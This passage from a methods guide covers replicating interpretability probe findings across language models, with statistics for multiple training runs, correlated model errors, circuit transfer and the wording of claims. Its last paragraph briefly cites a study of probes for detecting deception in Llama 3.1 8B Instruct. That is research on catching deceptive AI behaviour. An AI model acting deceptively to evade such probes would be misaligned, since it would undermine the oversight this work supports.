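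A second model may be worth looking at earlier, because comparing models could suggest a better description of a finding. Chughtai and colleagues similarly recognised the general method behind modular addition only when they compared several tasks. An informal look takes little work, but it shouldn't count as a replication until the probe has passed the other checks.

### Models for each range

The table lists what each range of the claim requires beyond the range above it.

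| Range | Models to add | What to test | Result that would narrow the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint | None | Steps 1 to 5 | The probe works only on the original sentence pattern. |
| This training recipe | Stanford's five runs of GPT-2 small | A new probe and a new intervention in each run | Some runs lack the effect. |
| GPT-2 at all sizes | GPT-2 medium, large and XL | Every layer, by number and by relative depth | The depth varies, or the direction no longer affects the verb in larger models. |
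| Decoder-only models | Families with different designs and data, and several runs of at least one | The same sentences, in models that can do the task | A model chooses the right verb but lacks the effect. |
| All transformers | Encoders, encoder-decoder models, and image or speech transformers, with Mamba for contrast | A property suited to each kind of input | Encoders lack the effect, or Mamba shows it equally. |

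Two studies offer templates for testing the widest range of models. *Where meaning lives* (2026) applies linear probes to every layer of encoders and decoders. Its main score is selectivity, with shuffled labels as the control, and it reports layer positions as relative depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) takes a similar approach to word forms in several languages. For inflection in Chinese text, linear probes halfway through the network had a selectivity of 0.43 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.35 in a Goldfish model and 0.27 in mT5-Base, an encoder-decoder model. All three values were higher than at the start of the network. These results would support a claim that inflection becomes easier to read over the first half of the layers in all three models, but not a claim that it is equally easy to read in each.

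A researcher can also keep GPT-2's design and change the training task. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probes two diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD. Both have the same 12-layer design and 124 million parameters as GPT-2 small, but they learn to restore corrupted text. Sentiment probes were most accurate at layer 8 in MDLM (84.7%) and at layer 11 in SEDD (83.2%). If the plural-subject probe worked in both models, its success couldn't depend on next-token prediction. As with BERT, the researcher would have to hide the verb.

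### More test sentences do not replace more models

The 95% accuracy in GPT-2 small comes from 2,000 test sentences. If the sentences are independent, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. This measures how precisely the researcher knows the accuracy in one model, not how much it would change in another. For models trained with three seeds each, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) therefore reports both a confidence interval within one trained model and the spread across seeds.

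The error in an average over several training runs has approximately this variance:

s² / (number of runs) + t² / (number of sentences)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is the standard deviation between sentences. Suppose s is 2 points. For an accuracy of 95%, t is about 22 points, because each answer counts as either 0 or 100.

| Runs | Test sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
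| 1 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.8 points |

Four more runs halve the error, while using a hundred times as many sentences barely changes it. With only one run, the researcher can't estimate s.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, introduced a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that accounts for both sources of error. They also trained BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and orders of the training text. For five runs of GPT-2 small, the method would work like this:

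1. Train a probe for each run and test all the probes on the same 2,000 sentences. Make a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each run, and enter 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Draw 2,000 rows at random with replacement, so that some sentences appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw five columns in the same way. The result might be runs 2, 2, 4, 5 and 1.
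4. Average the entries where the chosen rows and columns meet.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

If ℓ(i, j) is the entry for sentence i and run j, and the sums cover the drawn sentences and runs with their repetitions, each average is

θ* = (1 / number of runs) Σⱼ (1 / number of sentences) Σᵢ ℓ(i, j)

The method can also compare two conditions. To test whether reflecting the activations has more effect than a random change, the researcher draws one set of runs and sentences in each repetition, uses it for both conditions, and records the difference in effect. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this difference is negative. GPT-2 and Pythia have no matching runs, so the researcher draws their runs separately when comparing them.

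Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. One continues the training of an existing model on text with swapped pronouns, and the other trains a new model on such text from the beginning. They measured bias with sentences about 60 occupations. In the 25 ordinary BERT runs, the bias score varied from about 0.1 to 0.7, although the runs were almost equally accurate. Average bias was 0.256 with the first method and 0.192 with the second. The evidence for a difference depended on which source of error the test included:

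| What the test resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Sellam and colleagues resampled whole occupations because their bias score compares occupations. Someone who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear difference, even though the evidence came from just 60 occupations. The plural-subject study uses 200 nouns as subjects, and sentences that share a noun are not independent, so the researcher should resample nouns instead of individual sentences.

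Five runs are few for this method. Its mathematical guarantee applies only as the numbers of runs and sentences grow, and with five runs the method underestimates the variance between runs by about a fifth on average. OpenAI's checkpoint can't be treated as a sixth run, because it was trained on different data. Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where such a single model's score falls in the distribution of scores from the repeated runs.

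### How many models are enough?

Suppose that a share q of all models in the range lacks the effect. If a researcher draws k models at random, the probability that all of them show it is (1 − q)ᵏ. The largest q that is still compatible with k successes, at the usual 95% level, makes this probability 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Models tested, all with the effect | Share that could still lack it |
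|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A success in GPT-2 small alone is compatible with 95% of models lacking the effect. If all k models in a larger sample show the effect, the upper bound on the share lacking it is about 3/k. A single failure raises the bound considerably. If nine of ten models show the effect, the share without it could be as high as 39%, so leaving the failure out of the publication would be seriously misleading.

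The formula assumes independent random draws. This is realistic for training runs, because the seed is random. If all ten Pythia runs of one size show the effect, we can be 95% confident that at most 26% of runs with that recipe lack it. The assumption doesn't hold for model families, because nobody has drawn a random sample of them and their developers learn from one another.

### Related models count for less

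*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8, so models with neither in common still agreed much more often than chance would predict. More accurate models also agreed more often.

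Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since almost any model could choose certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by using other models to estimate how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen. They argue that the number of developers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so they resample models instead of pairs. The same precaution applies to training runs, because the 45 pairs formed by ten runs are not independent.

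Similarities between models probably have several causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and lists overlapping training data as one possible explanation. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree of language models from their behaviour that generally matches their real history. Both studies measure outputs, so they give only indirect evidence of internal similarity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* gives more direct evidence. The selectivity of its linear probes for Chinese inflection differed by at most 0.004 between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version at five depths, so counting these models as two replications would add almost no support for a general claim.

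Survey researchers use a simple correction for samples that contain groups of similar people. For k models in groups of m, it gives

effective number = k / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between members of a group. If r is 0.5, twenty models from five families of four are worth only eight independent models, and the share that could lack the effect rises from 14% to 31%. If the same correlation connects all the models, the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, even hundreds of models would be worth fewer than ten independent ones. The correction is only a rough guide here, since it concerns the precision of an average. The researcher also can't estimate r from a sample in which every model shows the effect.

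Choosing models that differ in ways that might matter is therefore better than collecting as many as possible. If the plural-subject result might depend on GPT-2's learned position vectors, one Pythia model with rotary positions is a better test than three more copies of GPT-2. Tieman and Markou offer a more automatic way to choose. They use the models' answers to open-ended questions to calculate an effective number of distinct models, between 1 and 5 for a group of five. Groups with high scores converged on the same wrong answer less often than other groups of similar ability. But models can phrase their answers differently and still represent plural subjects in the same way, so a list of design differences is probably more useful for this study.

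### Which models are available?

| Collection | Type | Parameters | Runs per size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 | Decoder-only | 124 and 355 million | 5 | OpenWebText instead of WebText |
| PolyPythias | Decoder-only | Five sizes, 14 to 410 million | 10 | No larger models |
| Pythia, main release | Decoder-only | Ten sizes, 14 million to 12 billion | 1 | No repeated runs above 410 million |
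| MultiBERTs | Encoder | 110 million | 25 | Only one size |
| OLMo 2 | Decoder-only | 1 to 32 billion | 1 | No comparable set of repeated runs |
| Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Decoder-only | Under 1 billion to hundreds of billions | 1 | Training data not public |

The MultiBERTs have 12 layers and a width of 768, like GPT-2 small, so they are convenient for comparing encoders with decoders. Researchers studying training can use 600 checkpoints from each Stanford run and 154 from each of the PolyPythias, but only five of the 25 MultiBERTs runs have intermediate checkpoints. The PolyPythias include the untrained network at step 0, so a researcher can compare each trained model with its starting weights.

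The largest gap is in repeated runs of big models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost.

### Can a circuit be transferred instead?

A researcher who has found a circuit in a small model might try to predict the corresponding circuit in a larger one with the kind of map that Shao and colleagues fitted between two models' components. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The first three columns of scores again combine faithfulness over many circuit sizes. The last column shows the transfer's gain over a random map as a share of the direct search's gain.

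| Models | Random map | Transferred circuit | Direct search | Share of advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

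Shao and colleagues report higher recovery, such as 50% for Llama 3 from 1B to 8B and 28% to 33% for Qwen, because they divide the transferred score by the direct score without subtracting the random score. After the subtraction, Qwen shows very little recovery. The transferred scores are also the best results from up to three ways of training the map.

Between Llama's 1B and 3B models, a map that matched layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on all six tasks, no better than a random map. A component's relative depth in a small model is therefore not enough to find its counterpart in a larger one. Training a better map requires running the larger model on many prompts, so the method saves some searching, but researchers must still examine that model. All the transfers were within one family, and none started from GPT-2.

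*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) matches components of two models whose activations are correlated, then measures how much the two circuits' connections overlap. The overlap was lower between GPT-2 and Llama (0.68 for modular arithmetic and 0.49 for factual questions) than between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters (0.82 and 0.74). Overlap doesn't show that GPT-2's circuit would perform the task in Llama, so it can at best suggest where researchers should look.

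### The plural-subject study at full size

To claim that transformers trained on text generally use the subject's number in this way, the researcher could follow the stages below. The estimates assume 10,000 sentences of about ten tokens. At every layer of every model, the researcher reruns the 2,000 test sentences with a reflected activation and with ten changes in random directions. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The times assume a processor that completes 10 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of the peak speed of current hardware.

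| Stage | Models | Operations, in units of 10¹⁵ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's GPT-2 small, and five copies with random weights | 0.8 | 1 minute |
| 2 | Five Stanford runs of GPT-2 small | 3.4 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | GPT-2 medium, large and XL | 49 | 1.4 hours |
| 4 | Ten runs of Pythia-160M, and OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B | 530 | 15 hours |
| 5 | 25 MultiBERTs, T5-Base and Mamba-130M | 18 | 30 minutes |

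The whole study would take about 17 hours of computing, though preparing the sentences and code would take the researcher much longer. Models split words into tokens differently, so the last token before the verb may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another. Mamba-130M is a useful contrast because its developers trained it on the same text collection as Pythia.

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as success. A reasonable rule would require at least 90% accuracy on unseen nouns and a reflection that changes the verb at least ten times as often as a random direction. Choosing the layer using separate sentences keeps deeper models from gaining an advantage just by having more layers to choose from. If two of the Stanford runs fail, the researcher should look for the reason before moving on to Llama, since an unexplained difference between seeds would make any difference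 between families hard to interpret.

### Is replication too expensive?

The strongest objection to such studies is the amount of computing that training requires. Each MultiBERTs run took about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, and all 25 runs took about 43,000 chip-hours. Few research groups could repeat this for a large model, and Trott thinks filling the gap will probably require cooperation between institutions.

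Reusing existing models takes much less compute than training new ones. Trott's study of previous-token heads covered 576 sets of weights and ran on a 2022 laptop. Not every study needs every kind of evidence, either. Trott points out that finding where a mechanism is located doesn't require checkpoints from partway through training.

Researchers can also save money by developing an experiment on the smallest suitable model. *Start Making Sense(s)* examines all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M but only 20 of Pythia-410M, which performed nearly as well as the 12-billion-parameter model on the study's task.

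Researchers can also limit the number of runs by repeating only the result that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial sequences before ordinary text improves language models. It uses one run for most settings and three for the setting its conclusions depend on most. Performance in every category of practical tasks changed in the same direction in all three runs. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

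CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, removes some of the work of testing further models. A researcher can use it to find and evaluate a circuit for a standard task in four lines of code, and can switch to another supported model by changing the model's name. A researcher who can't do even this can still make a narrower claim without further experiments.

### How to word the conclusion

A well-worded claim names the models tested and what they have in common. The wordings below apply if the plural-subject study succeeded at every stage.

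| Range | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint | "In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, a direction at layer 6 encodes the subject's number and affects the choice of verb in the English sentences we tested." |
| This training recipe | "We found such a direction in all five Stanford runs of GPT-2 small, though its weights differ between runs." |
| GPT-2 at all sizes | "All four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 have such a direction by the middle layers." |
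| Decoder-only models | "We found such a direction in all the models we tested from six decoder-only families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters." |
| All transformers | "The result also holds in BERT and T5, so it doesn't depend on left-to-right prediction. We did not test image or speech models." |

The last wording does not cover all transformers because the study included only text models. The researcher should also report the result for Mamba.

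Claims about the best depth for probing need similar care. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports over 54,000 probing evaluations on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The best depth was around 70% of the way up the model in Qwen3 and near 50% in the other two families. Probing at 60% depth, after a layer's second normalisation step, beat the usual baseline on 21 of 24 tasks, but in only 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task. It would be fair to conclude that probing usually works best between 50% and 70% depth, but naming 60% as the best depth would leave out the difference between families.

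Seth and colleagues apply the same principle to methods. They label six of CircuitKIT's 13 circuit-finding algorithms "stable" because the team tested them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They label the other seven "research" because the team had validated them only on GPT-2 and the names task, so users can see which methods might fail on another model.

Yoo and Skapars also acknowledge the limits of their deception probes. They write that their "strongest claims are still quite narrow" because they studied one model and one layer, used one source of training data, and ran no interventions to test whether the model uses the directions they found. They leave open whether the results hold in other model families. The abstract does name Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but its last sentence is about the robustness of probes in general. Adding "in this model" to that sentence would have made it consistent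 with the limitations section.
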